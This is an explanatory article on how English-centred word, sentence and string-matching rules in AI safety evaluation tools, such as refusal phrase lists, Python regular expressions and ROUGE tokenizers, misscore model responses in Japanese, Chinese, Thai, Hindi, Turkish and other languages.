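# English-Centric Word, Sentence and String-Matching Assumptions in AI Safety Evaluation Tools

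## How safety tools turn text into scores

Companies, academic researchers and government institutes test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see how they respond to dangerous or abusive requests. A typical test sends a model a few hundred such requests and counts how often it declines. Reading every reply by hand is slow, so testers use an evaluation harness, which is software that sends the prompts, processes the responses and computes the scores. Much of that processing relies on features of written English: spaces separate words, a full stop usually ends a sentence, and a stock phrase like "I'm sorry" is spelled the same wherever it appears. Many languages lack at least one of these features, so the tool can mislabel a response in Japanese or Turkish even when the model behaved as it would have in English.

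Suppose someone asks a model, in Japanese, how to forge a prescription, and the model answers 申し訳ございませんが、そのご質問にはお答えいたしかねます。 (roughly, "I am terribly sorry, but I find it difficult to answer that question"). A Japanese reader understands this as a clear refusal, although the verb ending *-kanemasu* ("find it hard to") contains no negative. Shop staff and call centres decline requests with the same ending. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by AI safety institutes from several countries, note that refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend to avoid direct rejection, which speakers would find rude.

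*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a common design for phrase detectors, which check each response against a list of English refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The detector counts a response that contains none of them as a successful jailbreak, meaning that the request got past the model's safeguards. The Japanese reply has no Latin letters, so it can't match any of these phrases, and the detector records the model's refusal as compliance.

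### From prompt to reported rate

The open-source tool garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, divides the job among several components. A probe supplies the prompts, a generator sends them to the model and collects the responses, detectors score each response, and an evaluator turns the scores into a report. (garak uses "harness" only for the component that coordinates the others.) Language matters most at the detector, where the program first splits or searches the response.

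Before comparing strings, many tools normalise the text, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences do not block a match. Lowercasing, for example, makes "Sorry" and "sorry" the same string. Tools can also normalise Unicode, the standard that gives each character or mark a number called a code point, because some characters can be encoded in more than one way. The Korean syllable 각 can be a single code point or a sequence of three (Unicode Consortium, 2025). The two versions look the same on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different strings unless the program first converts both to one form. By default, garak's string detector ignores case but applies no further normalisation.

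Some tools then split the response. They may keep only the opening sentence, on the assumption that refusals come early, or count words to report a proportion, or divide a long answer into chunks. This first split needs a rule for where a word or sentence ends. Tools that search the raw response skip this step.

The search takes two main forms. Substring matching looks for a listed entry anywhere in the text, so "hell" also matches "hello". Boundary matching accepts an entry only where it stands between spaces, punctuation or other detected word edges, which rules out "hello" but again requires the program to determine where words end. A harness may instead pass the response to a trained classifier or to a model judge, a second language model instructed to label the first one's output. Neither needs a phrase list, but both still split the text into tokens, and some classifiers drop whatever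 exceeds a length limit.

The last step is to aggregate the scores. A garak detector gives each response a number from 0.0 to 1.0, where 1.0 is a "hit", meaning the model failed, and the final report gives the rate of success or failure for each probe and detector. These rates don't show the text behind them, so someone can compare the percentages for Japanese and English without learning that the phrase list could never have matched a Japanese sentence.

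### What the rates count

The refusal rate is the share of responses that a tool labels as declining the request. If R is 1 when the tool detects a refusal and 0 otherwise, the refusal rate is the average of R over all responses. A refusal that the tool misses does not count, even if it is clear to a human reader.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a tool counts as answered. Measuring this literally would require checking whether each response supplies what the requester wanted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that keyword scoring checks only that the listed expressions are absent. With one response per request, the attack success rate is therefore 100% minus the measured refusal rate and adds no further information. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in words that are on the list and answers the rest, its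 attack success rate is 20%, but if it refuses the same 80 in words that are not on the list, the rate is 100%. Gibberish and off-topic replies also count as successes. garak's refusal detector, which its developers tag as English, likewise scores a response without a refusal message as "vulnerability found".

Testers often allow several attempts at each request and count the request as answered if any response passes. Each extra attempt is another chance for a missed refusal to count as a success. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the detector recognises each refusal with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A single attempt produces a false success 10% of the time. With four attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Real errors are seldom independent, because a model tends to repeat the same wording, so the true figure would probably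 be between 10% and 34%.

The harm rate is the share of responses that a tool labels as toxic or harmful, using a word list, a classifier or a judge. Vij and colleagues report an acceptability rate, which is close to the complement of the harm rate, but they also require responses to be relevant, so a harmless reply that is off-topic could fail. The harm rate can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because a reply may open with a warning and still give the instructions, or may neither refuse nor cause harm, as when a model with weak Swahili repeats the question back.

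Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rate often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. Likewise, comparing a model's rates for Thai and English tells us about the model only if the procedure that produces them works about equally well in both languages.

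### Code points, tokens, words and sentences

Programs measure text in several easily confused units. The smallest that matters here is the code point. A visible letter may need several code points, since many scripts use combining marks, which are code points that attach to the letter before them, such as a Thai tone mark or a Hindi vowel sign. Language models read and write text in subword tokens, which are often parts of words. Each family of models has its own vocabulary of tokens, so the number of tokens in a phrase depends on the model family. For example, one vocabulary may contain "answer" as a single token while another splits it.

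Words are harder to define. Microsoft's *Text boundaries* loosely defines a word as a sequence of characters with a specific meaning, while many programs use a much cruder rule and count any text between two spaces as a word. A sentence is a unit of grammar, but software usually approximates it by looking for punctuation that marks its end.

The phrase "I cannot answer" gives different counts in four languages:

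| | English | Japanese | Thai | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | I cannot answer. | お答えできません。 | ฉันตอบไม่ได้ | Cevaplayamam. |
| Code points | 16 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Subword tokens | depends on the model | depends on the model | depends on the model | depends on the model |
| Pieces between spaces | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pieces under Unicode's default word rules, without punctuation | 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
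| Words by dictionary or grammar | 3 | 2 to 5, by convention | 3 or 4, by convention | 1 |
| Sentence end mark | . | 。 | none | . |

Splitting at spaces yields one piece for each of the Japanese, Thai and Turkish sentences, but that piece is a single word only in Turkish. The Turkish sentence is one verb, *cevaplayamam*, made up of *cevap* ("answer"), *-la* (which turns it into a verb), *-ya* (ability), *-ma* (negation) and *-m* ("I"). The Thai sentence has separate words for "I", "answer", "not" and "can", written without spaces.

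Unicode's default rules err in the other direction, splitting some scripts too finely. They keep runs of alphabetic letters together, but they don't count Chinese characters, Thai letters or Japanese hiragana as alphabetic, so they put a boundary at nearly every character in those scripts. This produces the eight and nine fragments. The Unicode Consortium offers the rules as a default for programmers to adapt, and notes that finding word boundaries reliably in Thai, Lao, Chinese or Japanese requires dictionary lookup or some other mechanism. A program that does this is called a word segmenter.

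Even a character count can change a label. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak only if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least ten characters long. The Japanese phrase in the table has nine characters, including the end mark, so the rule labels it a refusal, which happens to be correct. But software can store the character で (*de*) as two code points, て plus a combining voicing mark. A program that counts code points would then count ten and label the same refusal a jailbreak, although it looks identical on screen.

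### How the writing systems differ

Chinese and Japanese writers put no spaces between words. Readers use their knowledge of the vocabulary to find the boundaries, and software has to imitate that knowledge. The mark that ends a sentence, 。, is a different code point from the English full stop and normally has no space after it. A rule that looks for a full stop followed by a space will therefore miss these sentence breaks.

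According to Ishida's *Thai Orthography Notes* (2025), Thai uses spaces to separate phrases rather than words, often where an English writer would put a comma or a full stop. A space may therefore fall at the end of a sentence or inside one, and no regular mark distinguishes the two. Full stops are a poor guide to sentence ends because Thai also uses them in abbreviations and numbers, for instance. Typesetters are supposed to break lines between words, but word boundaries can shift with context. Ishida gives the example of คนขับรถ, literally "person drive car", which is one word, "driver", in a sentence about a driver waiting in a car, but three words in a sentence about people who drive through a certain junction. Lao and Khmer writers also use spaces between phrases rather than words, according to W3C's *Approaches to line breaking*. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, but its spaces separate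 syllables.

Like English, Korean uses spaces and ends sentences with a full stop, but the text between two spaces may hold a stem together with the particles that mark its role. The Unicode Consortium gives the example 나는 Chicago에 산다 ("I live in Chicago"). Spaces divide it into three groups, but it has five words by Korean standards because the topic marker 는 and 에 ("in") count as separate words. A tool that requires a space on each side of an entry will not find "Chicago" in that sentence.

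Korean is agglutinative, meaning it adds grammatical meaning by chaining endings onto a stem. Turkish and Finnish do the same on a larger scale. From *cevap*, "answer", Turkish forms *cevaplarımızdan*, "from our answers". Spaces mark words in both languages, so tools can split the text, but a listed phrase covers only one of a noun's great many forms. Searching for the bare stem still misses some forms because stems change too. In Turkish, "my answer" is *cevabım*, with a *b*, and the Finnish *vastaus*, "answer", becomes *vastauksissamme*, "in our answers". Turkish also has both a dotted and a dotless *i*, and the capital of the dotless one is *I*, which English lowercasing wrongly turns into the dotted *i*.

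Hindi does put spaces between words (Ishida, 2026, *Devanagari (Hindi) Orthography Notes*), but its vowel signs can complicate word matching. After a consonant, Hindi writes vowels with combining marks, which software stores after the consonant even when they appear to its left. The word दिन, "day", consists of the consonant द, the vowel sign ि and the consonant न. If a tool defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, its result depends on whether it counts the vowel sign as a letter. Hindi spelling also varies. Both हिंदी and हिन्दी are accepted spellings of "Hindi", and a list that contains only one will miss the other.

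## What counts as a word

A program can find words by cutting text at spaces, running a word segmenter, or using a regular expression, which is a formula that describes a pattern of characters. The usual expression for a word matches any unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores.

On English, the three rules nearly agree. "I cannot answer this question" has five words under each of them, and they differ mainly over forms like "can't", which the regular expression splits at the apostrophe. The same sentence in four other languages gives these counts:

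| | Chinese | Thai | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 我无法回答这个问题。 | ฉันตอบคำถามนี้ไม่ได้ | मैं इस सवाल का जवाब नहीं दे सकता। | Bu soruyu cevaplayamam. |
| Pieces between spaces | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Runs of word characters in Python | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Words from a segmenter | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 8 | 3 |

On Chinese, the regular expression does no better than splitting at spaces and runs words together, but on Thai and Hindi it breaks words into pieces. The segmenter's counts all look reasonable. Two are ranges because conventions differ on whether 这个 ("this") and ไม่ได้ ("cannot") are one word or two.

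The Turkish refusal has three words under every rule, but Turkish word counts still aren't comparable with English ones. A filter that discards responses of fewer than five words would keep the English refusal and discard the Turkish one, because the single word *cevaplayamam* means "I cannot answer".

Linguists describe this difference in terms of morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) sorts languages by how they combine morphemes into words. Isolating languages such as Chinese and Yoruba typically have one morpheme per word. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish have several, with clear joins between them, while fusional languages blend them. In Spanish *habló* ("he or she spoke"), for example, the final *ó* marks both the past tense and the third person singular. Arabic and Hebrew blend morphemes more heavily.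 The same message therefore takes a different number of words in each type of language, even if everyone agrees where the word boundaries are.

Microsoft warns programmers that conventions and style guides within one language can call for different word boundaries. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that text alone does not always contain enough information to determine word boundaries. Developers who claim to follow its standard must declare any changes they make to the default rules. A Chinese word count is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the segmenter or convention used.

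### Word characters and boundaries in Python

Many evaluation tools, including garak, are written in Python, whose built-in `re` module handles regular expressions. In that module, `\w` matches one word character and `\w+` matches a run of them. `\b` matches the position where a word character meets a non-word character or the edge of the text, so `\bhell\b` matches "hell" only as a whole word.

*Regex, string with diacritics*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, uses the documentation to work out which characters count as part of a word. In Python, `\w` matches the underscore and any character Unicode classes as a letter or numeral. Combining marks have their own categories, so `\w` doesn't match them.

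Chinese characters and Japanese kana do count as letters. A Chinese sentence is one run of letters up to the next punctuation mark, so `\b` matches nowhere inside it. The search `\b无法\b` ("unable") fails on the sentence in the table because 无法 has a letter on either side. Even the English search `\bAI\b` fails on 作为AI助手 ("as an AI assistant") because the Chinese characters next to "AI" are letters too.

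In Hindi the missing marks do the damage. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") consists of six code points, alternately letters and marks:

| Code point | ह | ि | न | ् | द | ी |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | letter | vowel sign | letter | vowel-cancelling sign | letter | vowel sign |
| Does `\w` match? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Python's `\w+` returns three fragments of the word, ह, न and द. In the longer Hindi sentence, it returns ten matches for eight words, and only इस ("this"), which has no vowel sign, stays intact. A reader might not notice a count of ten instead of eight in a report, even though nearly all the matches are fragments.

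Boundary matching in Python can miss a Hindi word that is present and find one that is not. The pattern `\bनहीं\b` cannot match नहीं, the ordinary Hindi word for "not" and an obvious candidate for a refusal list, when a space follows it, as in normal running text. The word ends in a combining mark, and Python treats both the mark and the space as non-word characters, so there is no boundary between them. A whole-word search for कम ("less") also matches inside कमाई ("earnings"), because Python treats the vowel sign after कम as a non-word character and puts a boundary there.

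Whether a pattern matches a Thai word can depend on the neighbouring word. The pattern `\bไม่\b` finds ไม่ ("not") in the Thai refusal in the table, where the word before it ends in a tone mark. It misses ไม่ in a shorter refusal, ฉันตอบไม่ได้ ("I cannot answer"), where the letter before ไม่ is a consonant, so there is no boundary.

Python users have long complained about this. nlmiles (2007) reported on Python's issue tracker that a search for words in Hindi script split them into pieces. Marc-Andre Lemburg, a Python developer, replied that marks such as vowel signs usually separate words. Terry Reedy answered the following year that vowel signs are part of words and that Python 3 already allowed them in variable names. A programmer could thus call a variable हिन्दी but not match its full name with `\w+`. Martin von Löwis added that Unicode's guideline for regular expressions counts all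 marks as word characters, which earlier versions of the guideline had not required.

In 2013 Matthew Barnett tested the same word on that tracker page. Python's `re` matched one of its six code points, and the separate `regex` module matched all six. In *\b reports false-positives in Indic strings involving combining marks*, Storchaka (2017) called the boundary errors a known issue, recommended `regex` as a workaround and hoped for a fix in Python 3.7. In 2018 Reedy closed nlmiles's report as a duplicate of another, *python lib re uses obsolete sense of \w*.

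The fault was still present in Python 3.11.1, where the GitHub user xmo-odoo (2023) encountered it with the German letter *ö*. The pattern `\w+` matches *ö* when it is stored as a single code point, but not when it is stored as *o* plus a combining pair of dots. Normalising the text to the composed form fixes this for most European languages but not for Hindi, because Unicode has no single code points for most combinations of consonant and vowel sign.

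Switching to `regex` stops Hindi words from being split at marks, but it does not separate Thai words. Because `regex` counts marks as word characters, the four Thai runs in the table merge into one, and Thai fails in the same way as Chinese.

### Scoring answers without spaces

In *M2QA*, Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024) measured how much these errors change a reported score by scoring the same Chinese answers twice. Their benchmark has 13,500 questions in German, Turkish and Chinese, spread evenly over news, product reviews and creative writing. For an answerable question, the model must extract the shortest passage of the text that answers it.

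They began with the scoring code of SQuAD 2.0, a widely used English benchmark. The code gives partial credit using a score called F1. If P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, if the correct answer is "Peking University" and the model returns "at Peking University", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

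The SQuAD code splits answers into words at spaces. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the code treats an unspaced answer as a single word, and F1 gives credit only for an exact match. For example, if the correct answer is 北京大学 ("Peking University") and the model answers 在北京大学 ("at Peking University"), F1 is 0.

Engländer and colleagues rescored the same model answers using jieba, a Chinese word segmenter, instead of splitting at spaces. Every score for answerable Chinese questions rose, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 gained 28 points on news, from 18.9 to 46.9 out of 100. XLM-R Base, an older multilingual model that the team had trained on English questions, gained 1.4 points on the same texts, from 39.7 to 41.0.

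That unevenness changed the ranking of the models. XLM-R beat gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on Chinese news by 12 points when the text was split at spaces, but lost by 8 when it was split with jieba. According to Engländer and colleagues, only answers close to the correct passage can gain from finer splitting, and the larger language models gave more of those.

The gap between languages moved too. These are the scores of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on answerable questions:

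| | Turkish | Chinese, split at spaces | Chinese, split by jieba |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 56.1 | 27.9 | 49.3 |
| Product reviews | 57.3 | 26.0 | 40.5 |
| Creative writing | 44.3 | 35.3 | 48.2 |

The scoring code caused about three quarters of the model's apparent deficit in Chinese on news. With the code corrected, the model's Chinese score on creative writing went from 9 points below its Turkish score to 4 points above it. About half of the gap on product reviews remained, so the code doesn't fully explain the deficit.

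The rescored columns aren't quite a fair comparison either. Jieba splits Chinese into short pieces that can match separately, while a Turkish word still earns credit only if it matches in full, endings included. If the correct answer is *ev* ("house") and the model returns *evde* ("in the house"), it gets no credit. The texts and questions also differ between the languages. The change within the Chinese column is still clean evidence of the splitting rule's effect, because only that rule varied.

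### Searching without spaces

Search engines that index documents by word have the same difficulty. In *Better Than Whitespace*, Ogundepo, Zhang and Lin (2022) studied this problem using Mr. TyDi, which pairs questions from native speakers of 11 languages with Wikipedia text to search in the same language. They searched with BM25, which ranks passages by the terms they share with the question and gives rare terms more weight.

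They split the text in three ways: at spaces, with an analyser written for the language, and with the subword vocabulary of mBERT, a multilingual model. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the first correct passage is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if no correct passage appears in the first hundred results.

| | Japanese | Thai | Korean | Finnish | English |
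|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces | 0.007 | 0.191 | 0.221 | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| Language-specific analyser | 0.213 | 0.401 | 0.285 | 0.284 | 0.140 |
| mBERT subwords | 0.179 | 0.006 | 0.169 | 0.264 | 0.134 |

Splitting at spaces barely works for Japanese. It brought a correct passage into the first hundred results for 1.5% of questions, compared with 64.3% with the analyser. In Thai, it still did so for 51.3%, compared with 85.3%, perhaps because the spaces between phrases leave enough names and short expressions standing alone for the search to find. With results this different, a tester can't expect the same error in both languages just because neither puts spaces between words.

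Only part of the improvement comes from finding word boundaries. English has spaces, but its score still nearly doubles with the analyser, because the analyser also reduces words to stems and ignores very common ones. The Finnish gain is similar. The Japanese score increases 30-fold, which stemming could hardly explain.

### A perfect copy that scores zero

ROUGE is a family of measures that compare a generated text with a reference text by counting the words, word pairs or longer sequences they share. Researchers designed it for summaries, but testers can also use it to compare other kinds of text. Google's Python version, `rouge_score`, splits text into words with a default tokenizer that keeps only the letters *a* to *z* and the digits 0 to 9.

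The documentation of *紅 (kurenai)*, a small PyPI package that works around this, gives an example in which `rouge_score` compares the Japanese text いぬ ねこ ("dog cat") with itself and returns 0 for precision, recall and F1. The tokenizer deletes the Japanese characters before the comparison starts. Missing word boundaries are not the cause, since the text contains a space. A tester who used `rouge_score` this way to check whether a model had reproduced a forbidden passage in Japanese would get 0 for a perfect copy.

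ROUGE can also make the opposite error and rate contradictory texts as identical. AIは危険です means "AI is dangerous" and AIは安全です means "AI is safe", but the tokenizer removes the Japanese characters and reduces both to the single word "ai". The damage to Turkish text is less obvious because most of the letters survive, but *güvenli* ("safe") loses its *ü* and becomes two words, "g" and "venli".

Users have encountered the problem in several scripts. *ROUGE score problem*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and evaluation software, begins with two Arabic greetings that differ by one word but score 0 on every measure. One user suggests adding the Arabic letter ranges to the installed file, but another tried that on Persian and still got zeros. In a separate thread, *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, a respondent from the project confirms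 that Hugging Face runs Google's code and adds that it now accepts a tokenizer of the user's choice.

That option helps only users who know they need it. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) describes a "zero-ROUGE" phenomenon in machine-written Bengali stories, and *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's package can give zero or near-zero scores for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokenizer. Near-zero scores are more dangerous than zeros because a reader may blame the model for a score of 3 out of 100, but is more likely to check the code after seeing a column of zeros.

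### Counting words in instructions

Some benchmarks test whether a model obeys instructions that a short program can check, such as "answer in at least 300 words". The best known, IFEval, is in English. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz et al., 2025) extends it to French, Spanish and Japanese, with a native speaker in charge of each language. The Japanese version replaces the instructions on word counts and capital letters with others, including one that sets a minimum or maximum number of characters. It keeps the instruction that sets a number of sentences.

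Counting characters in Japanese avoids a meaningless word count, but the test is no longer the same across languages. On average, eight models followed the word-count instructions in English, Spanish and French 82.2% of the time, and the Japanese character-count instruction 89.3% of the time. These figures don't show that models control length better in Japanese, because the units differ and the Japanese figure comes from seven prompts.

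*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same instructions across 23 languages but changes the counting method. It counts pieces of text between spaces in languages such as English, French and Malay, and characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Tamil, Telugu and Hindi, it uses special ranges of Unicode characters. The grouping is partly a choice, since Korean and Hindi also use spaces.

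Changing the unit in an instruction from words to characters alters the task if the number stays the same. "I cannot answer this question" is five words in English and nine characters in Chinese, without the full stop. At that ratio, an English answer of 60 to 80 words would be roughly 110 to 145 characters in Chinese, so a limit of 60 to 80 characters would require a much shorter reply.

Under their scoring formula, a miscount can sharply lower a score. A response outside the permitted length scores 1 − 20R², with a minimum of 0, where R is its proportional deviation from the nearest limit. A response that is 20% too long or too short scores 0.2, and at about 22% the score reaches 0. Python's `\w+` overcounts the Hindi sentence in the first table by 25%. If the limit were eight words, a tool that used that pattern with this formula would give the sentence 0 even though it complies. Liu and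 colleagues' separate method for Hindi is meant to prevent such errors.

### Where word segmenters fall short

A good segmenter would have prevented many of the failures above. In Chinese, it can also remove false hits from substring matching. For example, 学生 ("student") occurs inside 大学生活 ("university life"), across the boundary between 大学 ("university") and 生活 ("life"). A substring search for 学生 matches this phrase, but a whole-word search after correct segmentation does not.

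Correct segmentation is difficult because the same string can often be divided in more than one way. 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life" if the first words are 研究 and 生命, but a program that always takes the longest matching dictionary entry will start with 研究生 ("graduate student"). In Thai, ตากลม is either ตา กลม ("round eyes") or ตาก ลม ("exposed to the wind"). Slang, new names and deliberate misspellings are even harder to segment because a dictionary may not contain them, and they are common in the abusive text that safety tools look for.

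Segmentation can also cause a phrase list to miss matches. If the list contains 无法回答 ("unable to answer") as one entry, but the segmenter splits the phrase into 无法 and 回答 in the response, a program that compares entries with single words will not find it. The developer has to segment the list with the same software and then search for sequences of words. Even then, the segmenter may split the same phrase differently in a response because of the surrounding text.

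Engländer and colleagues found that a segmenter can help on one kind of text and hurt on another. Besides changing the scoring, they used the segmenter jieba to insert spaces between words in the Chinese passages given to XLM-R. The model had learned from English to return answers with a space on either side, and in unspaced text it often returned the entire passage or declared the question unanswerable. On answerable questions, the inserted spaces raised its F1 from 8.8 to 25.2 for creative writing and from 8.8 to 22.1 for product reviews. F1 fell from 41.0 to 28.4 for news texts, which already contained some spaces.

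Agreement with human readers doesn't reliably improve either. Mondshine and colleagues collected about 20,000 human ratings of summaries in eight languages and calculated how well various automatic scores tracked them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, 0 none, and a negative figure that the score tends to rise as the human rating falls. For coherence, the correlations with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, were:

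| | Split at spaces | Language-specific tokenizer | mBERT subwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hebrew | −0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chinese and Yoruba | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Japanese and Turkish | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Better splitting changed the score for Arabic and Hebrew from misleading to nearly useless, and made the score for the other two groups slightly less reliable. The groups include Yoruba and Turkish, which use spaces, so a pooled figure may hide the effect on Chinese or Japanese. Japanese also had only one annotator. None of the correlations is high, so the choice of tokenizer may matter less here than the weakness of ROUGE itself. *Re-evaluating evaluation for multilingual summarization* likewise reports that standard measures are unreliable in English and worse in Chinese and Indonesian, even though Indonesian uses spaces and the Latin alphabet.

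Many languages have no dedicated segmenter. Ogundepo and colleagues counted 42 language-specific analysers in Lucene, the open-source library behind several major search engines, and Swahili was not among them. Researchers therefore combine whatever tools they can find. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) computes ROUGE with a dedicated Korean tokenizer, a generic splitter for Greek, Persian, Polish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, and a multilingual package's default for Khmer. Each choice is sensible, but the resulting scores are based on different units in different languages, which makes them hard to compare.

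### Subwords and characters

One way to treat every language the same is to split text into a multilingual model's subword tokens. *XL-HeadTags* (2024) does this in its ROUGE scorer for 104 languages, because some of those languages have no word tokenizer. How well subwords work varies by language, however. In the retrieval experiment, mBERT's subwords beat splitting at spaces in seven of the eleven languages, including Swahili, but scored 0.006 for Thai and 0.067 for Telugu, where splitting at spaces scored 0.191 and 0.343. Ogundepo and colleagues found that the subwords did better, relative to the analysers, in languages with larger Wikipedias.

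Splitting text into characters requires neither a dictionary nor training. It also restores partial credit. In the Peking University example, four of the five characters in the model's answer are correct and R is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A segmenter that keeps 北京大学 whole would give an F1 of 0.67, and one that divides it into 北京 and 大学 would give 0.8. Splitting at spaces gives 0, so the same small error can receive four different scores.

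But character overlap is weak evidence of shared meaning, because unrelated words often share letters. Mondshine and colleagues also tested chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. Its correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.02 for Chinese and Yoruba, 0.09 for Japanese and Turkish, and −0.46 for Arabic and Hebrew, all lower than for ROUGE-1 with text split at spaces. It did better than ROUGE-1 only for Spanish and Ukrainian, at 0.16 against 0.11.

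The length of a string also depends on what counts as a character. Python's `len` function counts code points, and हिन्दी has six. For a count of the characters users perceive, the Unicode Consortium recommends counting grapheme clusters, which keep a letter together with its marks. The current rules also join certain Hindi consonants, so हिन्दी has two clusters. Word boundaries should never fall inside a cluster, but Python's `\b` puts one there at every vowel sign.

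Even careful character counts are a poor way to compare length across languages, because scripts differ in how much they express per character. The prompts in M-IFEval average 211 characters in English and 79 in Japanese. They are not translations of each other, but the gap suggests that a common cut-off of, say, 100 characters would treat the two languages very differently. For M2QA, Engländer and colleagues set a separate limit on answer length for each language. They chose limits that would cover 97% of the answers in that language in an existing multilingual benchmark, which came to ten words for German, nine for Turkish and 22 characters for Chinese.

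## What counts as a sentence

A sentence splitter is a program that divides text into sentences. A safety tool may use one to score or translate a response one sentence at a time. Even people who mark sentences by hand don't always agree on where a sentence ends. *Where's the Point?* (Minixhofer, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2023) gives an example from a widely used collection in which a new sentence starts after a semicolon, and raises the question of whether a quotation is part of the sentence around it or a sentence of its own. These disagreements are small compared with the errors that a splitter designed for English makes on Chinese or Thai.

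### Splitters that depend on punctuation

The full stop is ambiguous even in English because it appears in abbreviations such as "Dr." and numbers such as "3.14" as well as at the ends of sentences (Wikimedia, *sentencex*). Most splitters therefore treat every end mark as a possible boundary and then rule out the false ones.

Punkt, which Tibor Kiss and Jan Strunk published in 2006, learns from unannotated text which full stops to rule out as sentence boundaries. Kiss and Strunk observed that abbreviations cause most of the errors in finding these boundaries. Punkt treats short words that usually come before a full stop as abbreviations, especially if they contain stops, as "U.S." does. It also recognises initials and ordinal numbers, and accepts the remaining end marks as boundaries. A capital letter on the next word can show that an abbreviation ends a sentence.

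Punkt is still in use, and NLTK, a popular Python library for processing language, includes it. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a corpus of scanned books in roughly 250 languages. Nupunkt, a modern version of Punkt, processes 97.9% of the books, and a neural network processes the rest, which are in languages whose punctuation differs more from English.

PySBD (Sadvilkar and Neumann, 2020) splits text into sentences using handwritten rules instead of statistics. It first replaces punctuation that does not end a sentence, such as the stop in "Dr.", with placeholder characters. It then cuts the text at the remaining marks with a simple regular expression and restores the original punctuation. The user has to specify the language, because each language has its own abbreviations and end marks. PySBD covers 22 languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Burmese, but not Thai, Korean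 or Turkish.

PySBD correctly split 97.9% of a set of 48 difficult English examples into sentences, while NLTK's Punkt correctly split 56.3%. The comparison favours PySBD because its developers wrote its rules to handle those examples. On biomedical abstracts the gap was much smaller, with PySBD scoring 97.0% and Punkt 88.0%.

### One paragraph in three languages

Consider a simplified English splitter that looks for full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It rejects a mark unless a space or the end of the text follows, and also rejects a full stop after a word on its list of English abbreviations. Here is the same short paragraph in three languages:

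- English: Dr. Li locked the medicine cabinet. The medicine keeps for 1.5 years. Please ask a doctor.
- Chinese: 李医生把药柜锁上了。药能保存1.5年。请咨询医生。
- Thai: นพ. หลี่ล็อกตู้ยาไว้ ยาเก็บได้ 1.5 ปี กรุณาปรึกษาแพทย์

The splitter produces these counts:

| | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marks found | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Left after the check for a space | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Left after the check for abbreviations | 3 | 0 | 1 |
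| Pieces produced | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual sentences | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In English, the check for a space rules out the decimal point and the abbreviation list rules out "Dr.", which leaves the three real sentence boundaries. In Chinese, the only mark the splitter finds is the decimal point, so it returns the whole paragraph as one piece. Adding 。 to its list of end marks would not change the result, because no space follows the first two 。 marks and the third is already at the end of the text. A developer would also have to drop the space requirement.

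The Thai result is worse, although the splitter produces more pieces. The abbreviation นพ. ("Dr.") is not on the English list, so the splitter cuts after it and misses both real boundaries inside the paragraph. One piece is just the title, and the other is the rest of the text. Many Thai writers omit the space after นพ., and then the splitter would not cut at all. Cutting at every space doesn't help either, because it divides the three sentences into six pieces.

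Wikimedia built the sentence splitter for its translation service MinT on a list of end marks from the Unicode standard, and it detects abbreviations separately for each language. The list works for Chinese and Japanese, which have their own end marks, but not for Thai, which has none.

Korean and Turkish cause much less trouble here than in word matching, since both use a full stop followed by a space. *Sentence Boundary Detection for Machine Translation*, by a developer of the translation program Argos Translate, describes a manual test of a multilingual model from the spaCy library. The model split Korean, Turkish, Russian and Arabic successfully but failed on Chinese, Thai and Urdu.

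### Splitters that learn from line breaks

Minixhofer and his co-authors tried to avoid depending on punctuation at all. Their program, also called Where's the Point, defines a sentence as any sequence of characters that a line break could plausibly follow. To train it, they removed the line breaks from web text in 85 languages and had a neural network predict where the breaks had been. The text's writers had already put in the breaks, so nobody had to mark up sentences. The researchers also deleted some of the punctuation so that the network had to use other clues.

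The network estimates the probability that a line break followed each character. Most breaks in web text end paragraphs, but the end of a sentence also gets a higher probability than the middle of one. Treating every character with a probability of at least 0.01 as a boundary therefore splits the text into sentences.

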